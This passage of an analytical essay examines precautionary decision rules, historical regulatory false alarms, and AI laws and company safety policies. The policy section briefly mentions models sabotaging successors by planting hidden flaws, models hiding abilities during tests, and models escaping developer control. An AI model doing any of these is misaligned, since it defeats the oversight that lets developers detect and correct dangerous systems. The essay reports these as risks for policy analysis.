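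The size of the catastrophe should matter too. Suppose a regulator had to choose between full and staged release. Both have the same chance of catastrophe, so if she compared only chances, she would find a tie at the first step. If she then compared only ordinary benefits, she would choose full release, which has a benefit of 10 rather than 6, even though its catastrophe is five times as bad. She can avoid this by comparing expected catastrophic losses at the first step, which are 1,000*p* for full release and 200*p* for staged release.

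A harder problem is deciding how large a loss counts as a catastrophe. Suppose *p* is known to be 2%. If the regulator sets the threshold at a loss of 100, staged release can cause a catastrophe, so she chooses no release. If she sets it at 500, staged release can't cause one, so it reaches the second step and wins there with an expected value of 1.88. Because the threshold can change the decision even when the technology stays the same, any company seeking approval would have a strong interest in raising it.

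Arbitrary lines are often useful. A speed limit of 50 km/h saves lives, even though driving at 51 is only slightly more dangerous than driving at 49. But under a lexical rule, a small difference in the size of a loss matters much more. No benefit can justify increasing the chance of a loss just above the line, while an ordinary benefit can justify increasing the chance of one just below it. Gardiner's "unacceptable" outcomes and Taleb and colleagues' "ruin" raise the same difficulty. It is smaller for ruin because extinction is a fairly clear boundary, so a rule that gives absolute priority to preventing extinction is less arbitrary than one that gives it to preventing any loss above €50 billion.

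### Stewart's two-step rule

Stewart reverses the order, putting trade-offs first and precaution second. He designed his rule for cases like the three-option example, where the decision-maker has a set of reasonable probabilities and can't choose between them.

First, the regulator keeps every option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. Decision theorists call these options *E-admissible*. Then she finds each remaining option's lowest expected value across the range and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. This second step, called *Γ-maximin* (gamma-maximin), resembles maximin but compares worst expected values instead of worst outcomes.

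If *p* is between 0.1% and 5%, all three options survive the first step. Full release is best at 0.1%, staged release at 2% and no release at 5%. Their lowest expected values all occur at 5%:

- full release: 10 − (1,010 × 0.05) = −40.5
- staged release: 6 − (206 × 0.05) = −4.3
- no release: 0

The regulator therefore chooses no release, as she would under plain maximin. If better evidence lowers the top of the range to 2%, staged release is worth at least 1.88 at every probability in the range. No release is then never the best option, so the first step removes it. At 2%, full release is worth 10 − (1,010 × 0.02) = −10.2 and staged release is worth 6 − (206 × 0.02) = 1.88, so she chooses staged release. Under plain maximin she would still choose no release.

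The two-step rule's main advantage over maximin is therefore that evidence can change its answer. In complete ignorance, its second step is the same as maximin, and with a single known probability, the whole rule is the same as maximizing expected value. Stewart offers Γ-maximin as a reply to Bartha and DesRoches, who had rejected maximin as an account of precaution because they saw no connection between it and ordinary decision theory.

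In this example, the second step alone would give the regulator the same answers, and in effect she acts as if the highest probability in the range were the true one. She chooses full release if the top of the range is below about 0.5%, staged release if it is between 0.5% and 2.9%, and no release above that. A single expert who persuades her to raise the top of the range from 2% to 3% can therefore block the technology, even if everyone else thinks the chance is 0.1%. Someone has to decide which estimates are reasonable enough to include before applying Stewart's rule.

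The first step matters in other cases, and sometimes it makes the rule less cautious. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, of which between 20 and 80 are red and the rest are black. You can bet on red, bet on black, or take €4. A correct bet wins €10. Each bet has an expected value between €2 and €8, and whatever the number of red balls, at least one of the bets is worth €5 or more. The €4 is therefore never the best option, so the first step removes it. The second step then leaves you with one of the bets, either of which could be worth only €2 on average, even though a cautious person might well prefer the certain €4.

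A certain payment of €5 would be E-admissible, because all three options would be equally good if there were 50 red balls, so you would take it. Raising the payment from €4.99 to €5 therefore raises your guaranteed average payoff from €2 to €5. Stewart acknowledges that some people will object to any rule that puts one consideration strictly before another, because they think a large enough gain in security should justify some sacrifice elsewhere. He leaves open whether anyone can state that view precisely and coherently.

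### Caution when the probabilities are known

Stewart's rule is cautious only when the probability is uncertain. If scientists knew that *p* was exactly 2.5%, staged release would be worth 0.85 and the regulator would choose it. If they knew only that *p* was between 0.1% and 5%, she would choose no release. It seems odd to protect people less from a danger just because scientists have measured it precisely.

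In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Lara Buchak (2023) argues that *risk-avoidance* is a better basis for the precautionary principle than *ambiguity-aversion*. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities, while risk-avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight in a decision even if we know their exact probabilities. She also prefers risk-avoidance as a basis for Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. In her view, risk-avoidance identifies the ethical facts that should matter to people who hold these principles.

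She also shows how either basis can support principles that give worse scenarios extra attention without ignoring everything else. As a simple example, the regulator could multiply the probability of the catastrophe by some factor before calculating the expected value. If *p* is known to be 1%, staged release has an expected value of 3.94, so she would choose it under an ordinary calculation. If she doubles the weight of the catastrophe, staged release is worth 6 − (206 × 0.02) = 1.88 and she still chooses it. If she triples the weight, it is worth 6 − (206 × 0.03) = −0.18 and she chooses no release. If she gave the worst outcome all the weight, she would be using maximin again.

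This approach does not require a definition of catastrophe, because it gives extra weight to the worst outcome of each option, however bad that outcome is. But someone must choose the weight, and in this case doubling it leads to a different decision than tripling it. An investor can choose a weight that suits her own attitude to risk, but a regulator is choosing for millions of people, some of whom would accept a much larger risk than others, and science cannot determine whose attitude she should adopt.

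Risk-avoidance doesn't replace rules for deep uncertainty either, because the regulator in this example had to know that *p* was 1%. If she had only a range, she could apply the extra weight to the highest probability in it, but she would then be cautious twice, once about the evidence and once about the outcome. Some people may want that, but she should do it openly.

### When no release can also end in catastrophe

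Not releasing the technology has done well so far partly because the example assumes that this option carries no risk. Suppose instead that either form of release would prevent a kind of pandemic, and that without a release there is a chance, *q*, of losing 500. Experts put *q* between 0.1% and 1%, so the expected value of not releasing is now between −0.5 and −5. The next table adds this case to the two earlier ones.

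| Rule | *p* between 0.1% and 5% | *p* between 0.1% and 2% | *p* between 0.1% and 5%, and no release can lose 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No release | No release | Staged release |
| Gardiner's core principle | No release, if its conditions hold | No release, if its conditions hold | No answer |
| Ruin argument, if every catastrophe here is ruin | No release | No release | No answer |
| Lexical rule, if a loss of 200 is catastrophic | No release | No release | No answer |
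| Two-step rule | No release | Staged release | Staged release |

Under maximin, the regulator switches to staged release because its worst outcome, −200, is now the least bad. She would switch even if the pandemic had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening and the technology had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anyone who can describe a bad enough consequence of refusing the technology can therefore reverse her decision. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would exclude the most far-fetched outcomes, but not a pandemic that experts take seriously.

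Gardiner's principle doesn't apply because its second condition fails. Maximin can now guarantee only that the loss won't exceed 200, and the regulator cares a great deal about doing better than that. Sunstein's questions are more helpful. Staged release has a smaller possible loss and a larger possible gain than no release, so he could recommend it without any probabilities, though he would presumably use the ranges if he had them.

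If the ruin argument treats the harm as infinite, all three options are infinitely bad and none is better than another. Taleb and colleagues could instead ask the regulator to minimize the chance of ruin, which would turn their argument into a lexical rule. But that rule gives no answer here either, because the ranges for *p* and *q* overlap and nobody can say which catastrophe is more likely. Nor can the regulator move on to ordinary benefits, because the rule allows that only when the chances of catastrophe are tied, and she has no reason to think they are. If she learned that *p* was 1% and *q* was 0.9%, the rule would favour no release. Comparing expected catastrophic losses would instead favour staged release, with a loss of 2 (200 × 1%), over no release, with a loss of 4.5 (500 × 0.9%).

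The two-step rule still gives an answer. Each option is best for some combination of *p* and *q*, so the first step eliminates none of them. Their lowest expected values are −40.5 for full release, −4.3 for staged release and −5 for no release, so the regulator chooses staged release. The margin is narrow. If the highest reasonable value of *q* were 0.8% instead of 1%, the lowest expected value of no release would be −4, and she would choose that option instead.

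Risk-avoidance also gives an answer if the probabilities are known. With *p* at 1%, *q* at 0.5% and triple weight on each catastrophe, staged release is worth −0.18 and no release is worth −500 × 0.015 = −7.5. So the regulator who refused the technology when refusal was safe would now allow a staged release.

She may also be able to change the options. Taleb and colleagues recommend changing them so that none can end in ruin, and the same idea works for smaller disasters. If tighter limits on a staged release cut the possible loss from 200 to 50 without reducing the benefits, the release would be worth 6 − (56 × 0.05) = 3.2 even at a 5% chance of catastrophe. The two-step rule would then recommend the staged release in all three cases, and a lexical rule would too if a loss of 50 fell below its line. Only a regulator who followed maximin, or who still considered a loss of 50 unacceptable,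 would have a reason to insist on no release when that option was safe.

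## What past precautionary decisions show

The choice between these rules depends partly on which mistake governments tend to make. Steel's claim that seriously harmful and unnecessary regulations have been rare supports the more cautious rules. Researchers have tried to check this claim against past decisions, but their findings depend heavily on how they choose their cases.

### Warnings that governments ignored

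The best-known collection of case studies is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001. It covers 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators and others then did about it.

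Some of the delays were long. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but France did not ban all forms of it until 1997. Governments responded faster to CFCs. Scientists suggested in 1974 that they could destroy ozone, some countries restricted them from 1977, and an international treaty to phase them out followed in 1987.

Sometimes officials knew about a danger and hid it. According to the OECD, as soon as vets had diagnosed the first cases of mad cow disease, senior British officials realised it might threaten human health. They chose not to regulate and kept the information from the public. The Chief Medical Officer didn't hear of the disease until March 1988, by which time people had been eating infected meat for well over a year.

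Every case in the 2001 collection is a missed harm. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. They also started with hazards already known to be real and looked back for the first warning. This method can show that governments sometimes ignore good warnings for decades, but not how often such warnings prove correct. Suppose scientists had published 100 equally credible warnings and only 14 came true. A historian who studied those 14 would find only missed harms, while a government that had acted on all 100 would have acted on 86 false alarms. Acting on all of them might still have been right if the 14 harms were bad enough, but the case studies alone couldn't show whether it was.

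The European Environment Agency published a second volume in 2013. Like the first, it mostly covers missed harms, although PreventionWeb counts five stories in which a quick response to a warning was beneficial. The agency acknowledged the lack of false alarms in the first volume as a gap and added a chapter on them to the second.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, builds on a 2007 review by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The reviewers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks to find precautions that somebody had called unnecessary. They found 88, most of them in a few books by critics of regulation.

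They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Authorities must have taken regulatory measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they define as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
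| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it does so through a mechanism that appears irrelevant to humans. American regulators also withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and were slow to approve other irradiated foods that proved safe. The other two false alarms didn't block anything. In one, the Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 to have extra corn planted because it expected a plant disease to ruin the harvest again, but the disease did much less damage than the year before.

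The last case, swine flu, was the only one of the four in which the precaution killed people. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Some of his colleagues thought it would then take too long to distribute. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before massive outbreaks began.

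About 40 million Americans were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The feared pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong given what scientists knew at the time. This is a fair point, because a reasonable precaution will often turn out to be unnecessary, just as most people who insure their houses never have a fire.

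The 88 cases are all complaints about precaution, so they leave out any precaution, needed or not, that nobody complained about. Four out of 88 is therefore not precaution's error rate. The share of false alarms also depends on the 32 undecided cases. Without those and the 11 that nobody regulated, four of the remaining 45 were false alarms, or about 9%. If all 32 proved harmless and governments had regulated every one, the figure would be 36 out of 77, or 47%.

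Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects to how the reviewers identified real risks. He argues that they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. These standards could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the reviewers found so few false alarms. Their list of real risks includes some surprising entries, such as monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators in Europe and the United States allow. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but are confident that the literature contains few genuine false alarms.

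Their definition also leaves out much of what worries critics such as Sunstein, because it depends only on whether the danger was real, not on whether the precaution did more good than harm. DDT, for example, counts as a real risk however many people die of malaria without it. Someone could therefore accept the reviewers' count and still think that many precautions caused more deaths than they prevented.

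Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", partly because governments can quickly correct over-regulation and partly because over-regulation can encourage innovation. The saccharin scare helped other sweeteners reach the market. The swine flu mistake was obvious within a year, but regulators took until 1983 to allow irradiated spices, and many shoppers remained reluctant to buy irradiated food afterward.

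### Why some mistakes leave no trace

A deeper problem affects all such reviews. Suppose a government bans a pesticide that would have killed 500 people over 20 years. Those people go on living, and nobody can ever name them. If the pesticide was in fact harmless, nobody dies of it either, and the only effect is that harvests are smaller than they could have been. An observer sees much the same thing in both cases:

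| | The activity is harmful | The activity is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Government allows it | Victims, lawsuits and a record of ignored warnings | The benefits, and no victims |
| Government blocks it | No victims, so the ban may look needless | No victims, so the ban may look successful |

Missed harms are easier to document than false alarms, which tend to stay hidden because a ban stops people from gathering evidence that the activity was safe. Some of the cases that Hansen and Tickner call undecided may be undecided for this reason.

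People disagree about whether losses from precaution or losses from inaction are easier to overlook. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, point out that it is "difficult to miss what we never had". Both can be right, because a company knows what it paid for a filter but not what an abandoned product would have achieved.

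Researchers can sometimes tell what a precaution prevented by looking at places that chose differently. Around 1960, West Germany and Britain allowed pregnant women to take the sedative thalidomide, while the United States did not approve it. Thousands of children in countries that sold the drug were born with severely malformed limbs, which showed the harm the United States had avoided. By contrast, swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world in the winter after the Fort Dix outbreak, so the American vaccinations can't explain its absence.

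Another approach starts with warnings instead of outcomes. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, long enough ago for scientists to have settled many of them. He took them from a list by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, who had narrowed more than 200 episodes to 45 without strict criteria. Starting with warnings avoids selecting cases because they ended badly, but the sample still leaves out warnings that never reached the news.

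Steel's claim therefore has only partial support. Governments have ignored good warnings for decades, and critics have struggled to produce many proven false alarms. But we would expect proven false alarms to be scarce even if needless precautions were common, so we can't tell from any of these studies which mistake happens more often.

### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Economists can sometimes estimate the harm from a precaution even if they can't identify the victims. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people responded by using less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate that the higher prices killed more people than the accident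 did.

The effects of a price rise are usually hard to measure because prices and demand affect each other. A cold winter, for example, can raise both electricity prices and deaths. In Japan the rise came from the shutdown, so the economists could treat it as independent of how much electricity people wanted. But the government was also urging households to save power after the disaster, which may explain part of the fall in energy use.

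The shutdown's benefit was a lower chance of another accident, so the comparison with the accident that had already happened doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake. Suppose the higher prices killed 1,000 people, and the shutdown removed a 2% chance of an accident that would have killed 10,000. The shutdown then prevented 200 deaths on average and caused 1,000. If it had removed a 20% chance, it would have prevented 2,000. A full account would also include the land that a second accident could have made uninhabitable and, against the shutdown, the air pollution and greenhouse gases from the extra fossil fuel.

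Japan could reverse the shutdown, and has since restarted some of the reactors, but the deaths it caused were permanent. The government might have prevented some of those deaths without running the reactors, for instance by paying part of poorer households' heating bills. The study therefore gives more reason to address the side effects of a shutdown than to avoid shutting reactors down.

### The disputed cost of delaying Golden Rice

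The deaths caused by delaying a product are much harder to estimate when hardly anyone has used it. Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, but the Philippines didn't approve it for commercial growing until 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

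Supporters of Golden Rice blame strict regulation and anti-GMO campaigns for a large number of deaths. Any such figure is the product of several guesses. Suppose a lack of vitamin A kills 50,000 children a year in some region, and Golden Rice would reach 20% of them and save half of those it reached. Each year of delay then leads to 5,000 deaths, and ten years lead to 50,000. But critics say that plant breeders needed many years to produce varieties that farmers would want to grow. If regulation caused only two of the ten years of delay, it led to 10,000 deaths. If the rice would also have reached only 5% of the children, the figure falls to 2,500.

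The estimate also depends on what would have happened without the rice. Health workers can give children vitamin A capsules, and a child who would have received them anyway doesn't count as a life lost to the delay. These uncertainties don't mean the delay did no harm, and even 2,500 deaths would be a terrible loss to accept in guarding against a harm with little evidence behind it. But a campaigner can reach almost any total by choosing the inputs, and the delay itself prevented people from measuring two of them: how many families would eat the rice and how well it would work.

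Hansen and Tickner's review couldn't have settled the matter either, because it lists genetically modified organisms among the undecided cases. A delay in approving one therefore wouldn't count as a false alarm, even if children died as a result.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine pauses

A government can end a short pause as soon as it knows more, which can make a pause look like the safest kind of precaution. In March 2021, Denmark, Germany, France, Italy and several other European countries stopped giving the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Most of the countries soon resumed using it, often only for older people, but Denmark never did. In April the agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect, so the reports had identified a real risk.

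Confidence in the vaccine took longer to return than the injections did. In polls later that March, most French and German respondents considered it unsafe. Total vaccination recovered much better, and by the end of August about 70% of adults in the European Union were fully vaccinated, mostly with other vaccines. A country that depended on AstraZeneca's vaccine would not have had those alternatives.

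It isn't clear how much of the distrust came from the pauses. Many people in France and Germany already had doubts about the vaccine, and news of a real side effect would have worried people even if no government had reacted. Governments that kept using the vaccine might also have lost trust once the link to clots became clear. Comparing these countries with Britain, which never paused, helps only a little, because the vaccine was developed at Oxford and millions of Britons had already had it.

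Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend more on its lasting effects than on its length. Suppose a country gives 50,000 people a day their first dose of a vaccine and pauses for four days. This delays 200,000 vaccinations, which the country can make up later. But if the pause also persuades 2% of a population of 10 million never to have the vaccine, another 200,000 people remain unprotected.

### Comparing Europe and the United States

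Europe has a reputation for being more cautious than the United States, though some commentators claim the opposite because American regulation is more legalistic and adversarial. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested these impressions in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, using a random sample rather than picking famous disputes.

Researchers compiled a list of 2,878 risks from the literature, drew 100 at random, and compared how the United States and Europe had regulated them in every year from 1970 to 2004. The scores reflected how early and how strictly each side had acted, and ran from −1, where American rules were stricter, to +1, where European rules were stricter (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014). On average, the two sides' levels of precaution were very similar. The United States was more precautionary on 36 of the 100 risks.

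An average near zero doesn't mean that the two sides regulate alike. If Europe scored +1 on hormones in beef and the United States scored −1 on diesel fumes, the average would be zero even though they disagreed completely about both. This seems closer to what happens. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already concluded that neither side is "categorically" more precautionary and that the pattern depends on the risk. None of the explanations they considered, such as legal systems, protectionism and public perceptions of risk, fully accounted for the pattern.

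The European Union has included the precautionary principle in its treaties since the 1990s, while the United States has no equivalent general commitment. Their similar average scores over the 35-year period suggest that adopting the principle may have affected overall strictness less than either its supporters or its critics expect. But the EU made that commitment about two thirds of the way through the period, so the averages might not show a change after that.

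The scores also don't show which side was right. The average could be zero even if both sides were far too cautious, or not nearly cautious enough. To find out, researchers would have to look at the risks on which the two sides differed and compare what happened to people afterwards, as doctors could with thalidomide.

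## What AI laws and company policies commit to

Endorsing the precautionary principle may have little effect on how strictly a government regulates, so it is more useful to look at what governments and companies have agreed to do about AI. Few of the commitments in place by October 2026 mention precaution, but each has a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy.

### UNESCO's recommendation

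UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a voluntary set of principles that the members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. It mentions precaution only as one of the environmental standards that AI developers and users must follow. But under it, a human should also have the final say when a decision is understood to have an effect that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or when it may involve life and death.

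The words "difficult to reverse" avoid the need for a sharp line between permanent and recoverable harm. The knowledge condition is fairly demanding, though, because somebody must already recognize that the effect is hard to reverse. Requiring a human to make the final decision is also a limited remedy. If a surgeon accepts an AI system's mistaken advice to amputate a leg, the patient loses the leg even though a human made the final decision. An official who has to approve 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each.

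Another paragraph goes much further, calling for a risk assessment and measures to prevent the harm whenever "any harm" to people, society or the environment is possible. A government that took this literally would face Sunstein's paralysis problem, because withholding a medical AI system can also harm people.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but many of its duties start later. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes its requirement that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, where appropriate, to halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Halting a system doesn't undo harm it has already caused. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and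 August 2028.

When the European Commission considers adding a use to the EU AI Act's high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to take into account how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome. It may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. The Act also requires companies to report "serious incidents", which include a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A three-day blackout might not count as such a disruption, because it must be irreversible as well as serious, but the blackout would still be a serious incident if someone died.

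The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to fall under these rules if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer's duties to test the model and reduce its risks can therefore apply before anyone has evidence of harm.

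The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. It can demand further safeguards if an official evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Like the *Pfizer* court, the Act requires an assessment before authorities impose safeguards on these grounds.

### California's frontier law

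California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down fully. Because a shutdown could itself cause harm, they would also have had to consider, when carrying one out, whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, adopted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state.

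This harm condition is unusually precise, but it doesn't mention irreversibility. It also misses harms that add up across incidents, since a thousand separate incidents with 40 deaths each would all fall below the limit. The law mostly requires disclosure, so a company with a weak framework can comply by publishing it and following it. But this also makes the law easier to justify on limited evidence. Alan Randall would accept weaker evidence for remedies that produce more evidence, so he would have less reason to object to a reporting duty than to a ban.

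The companies' policies are more ambitious than this law, but the companies can rewrite them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but it still manages the most serious risks through its own framework.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It adds a capability to this list only if the risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable".

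The "or" at the end resembles the one in the Rio Declaration, but here the risk must also be severe. The criteria exclude small permanent losses and large losses that build up slowly and people could repair, such as a rise in unemployment over ten years.

OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable is strange for a precautionary rule, because it excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. The company can reply that it needs some measurement to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. It keeps a separate list of less well-understood dangers, such as models that hide their abilities during tests, but these don't trigger the same safeguards.

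When a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked area, OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI commits to having safeguards during development too. It reserves the right to adjust these requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a firmer rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the old policy included a commitment to pause.

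Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped this. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that developers of dangerous models make a "strong argument" that the models won't cause a catastrophe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread group wanted, but Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard if its competitors don't.

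It still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
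- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay its own models until its safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Both commitments depend on evidence about competitors. If Anthropic can't tell how close a rival is, it may not be bound by either, however worrying its own model looks. Uncertainty about other companies can therefore be a reason to postpone protection under this policy, although the Rio Declaration rules out using uncertainty about harm that way.

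Anthropic's reasoning also has a weakness if everyone adopts it. Suppose each of three companies adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can correctly argue that stopping alone would leave two thirds of the risk in place. If all three reason this way, none stops and the risk stays at 6%, even if they would all prefer to stop together. As a check, Anthropic now requires its board and an independent trust to approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

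The policy's sabotage threshold applies when an AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model that helps to train its successor might plant a hidden flaw in it. The rise in probability is the irreversible part, since the catastrophe might never happen. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. Better monitoring can therefore make an irreversible harm reversible.

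### Claude's constitution

Anthropic also calls for caution in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes the character and behaviour it hopes the model will have. Under it, Claude should consider how severe and how reversible a possible harm would be. When Claude works independently, it should take special care before doing anything destructive, because that is usually the most worthwhile time to stop and ask a human. Anthropic doesn't expect the transition to powerful AI to go perfectly, and it wants people to be able to correct their mistakes.

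Having Claude ask before deleting files resembles Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on a small scale. Suppose asking takes two minutes of a user's time, and deleting a folder has a 1% chance of destroying a month's work. If a month's work takes 160 hours, the expected loss from deleting without asking is 96 minutes. But the constitution can only guide training, so it doesn't guarantee that Claude will ask.

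The table compares these commitments.

| Commitment | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Is irreversibility mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's rule on human decisions | Effects that are hard to reverse, or life-and-death decisions | People understand that the decision has such an effect | A human decides | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | High capability for basic duties; substantiated concern for extra safeguards | Test models and reduce risks; the Commission can intervene | Elsewhere in the Act |
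| California's frontier law | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Foreseeable and material risk | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Not in the harm condition |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Plausible and measurable risk | Safeguards before release, and at the top level during development | Yes, as "irremediable" |
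| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats or destabilization of global systems | A model reaches a capability threshold | Report on risks; delay in two situations | Yes, for sabotage |
| Claude's constitution | Any harm, weighed by severity and reversibility | Claude's own judgment | Weigh the harm; ask before destructive actions | Yes |

### Does international law already require regulation?

Most of these commitments are voluntary, and the two laws cover only the EU and California. Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges every state to regulate AI's existential risk. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

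1. Many leading experts think AI might threaten human existence, though scientists disagree about it.
2. The precautionary principle covers serious or irreversible threats of this kind, because it is now a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment.
3. It requires states to act and doesn't merely permit them to.
4. The right to life separately obliges states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, including those that private companies create.
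5. States must therefore regulate AI's existential risk.

Step 3 relies partly on a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which tied precaution to a state's duty of due diligence. That duty applies even when evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

Step 2 is the weakest. Druzin and his colleagues argue that the principle has spread beyond the environment, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety, and a ruling that precaution is a general principle of EU law. But the treaties bind only their parties, and only on their own subjects. Under the WTO agreement, members "may" act provisionally when evidence is insufficient, but they don't have to. EU law doesn't bind countries outside the EU. States have also repeatedly written the principle into treaties,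 which suggests they didn't think it already applied everywhere.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites some contrary authorities in its footnotes. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that outside environmental law, the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel said in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that in general international law, its reach "is restricted to the environment". The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has since given the principle more force, most recently in a 2024 opinion on climate change. But the tribunal's opinions concern the marine environment, so they are weak evidence that the principle covers software.

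Druzin and his colleagues also point out that the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. This is a good reason for states to extend the precautionary principle to AI, but it isn't evidence that they have.

Step 4 is more promising because the right to life binds states whatever the status of the precautionary principle. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, expects states to guard against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. It endorses a precautionary approach by name only when discussing the environment. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running a reservoir or a waste site near people's homes, but engineers understand how a reservoir can flood a town much better than anyone understands how AI might end humanity.

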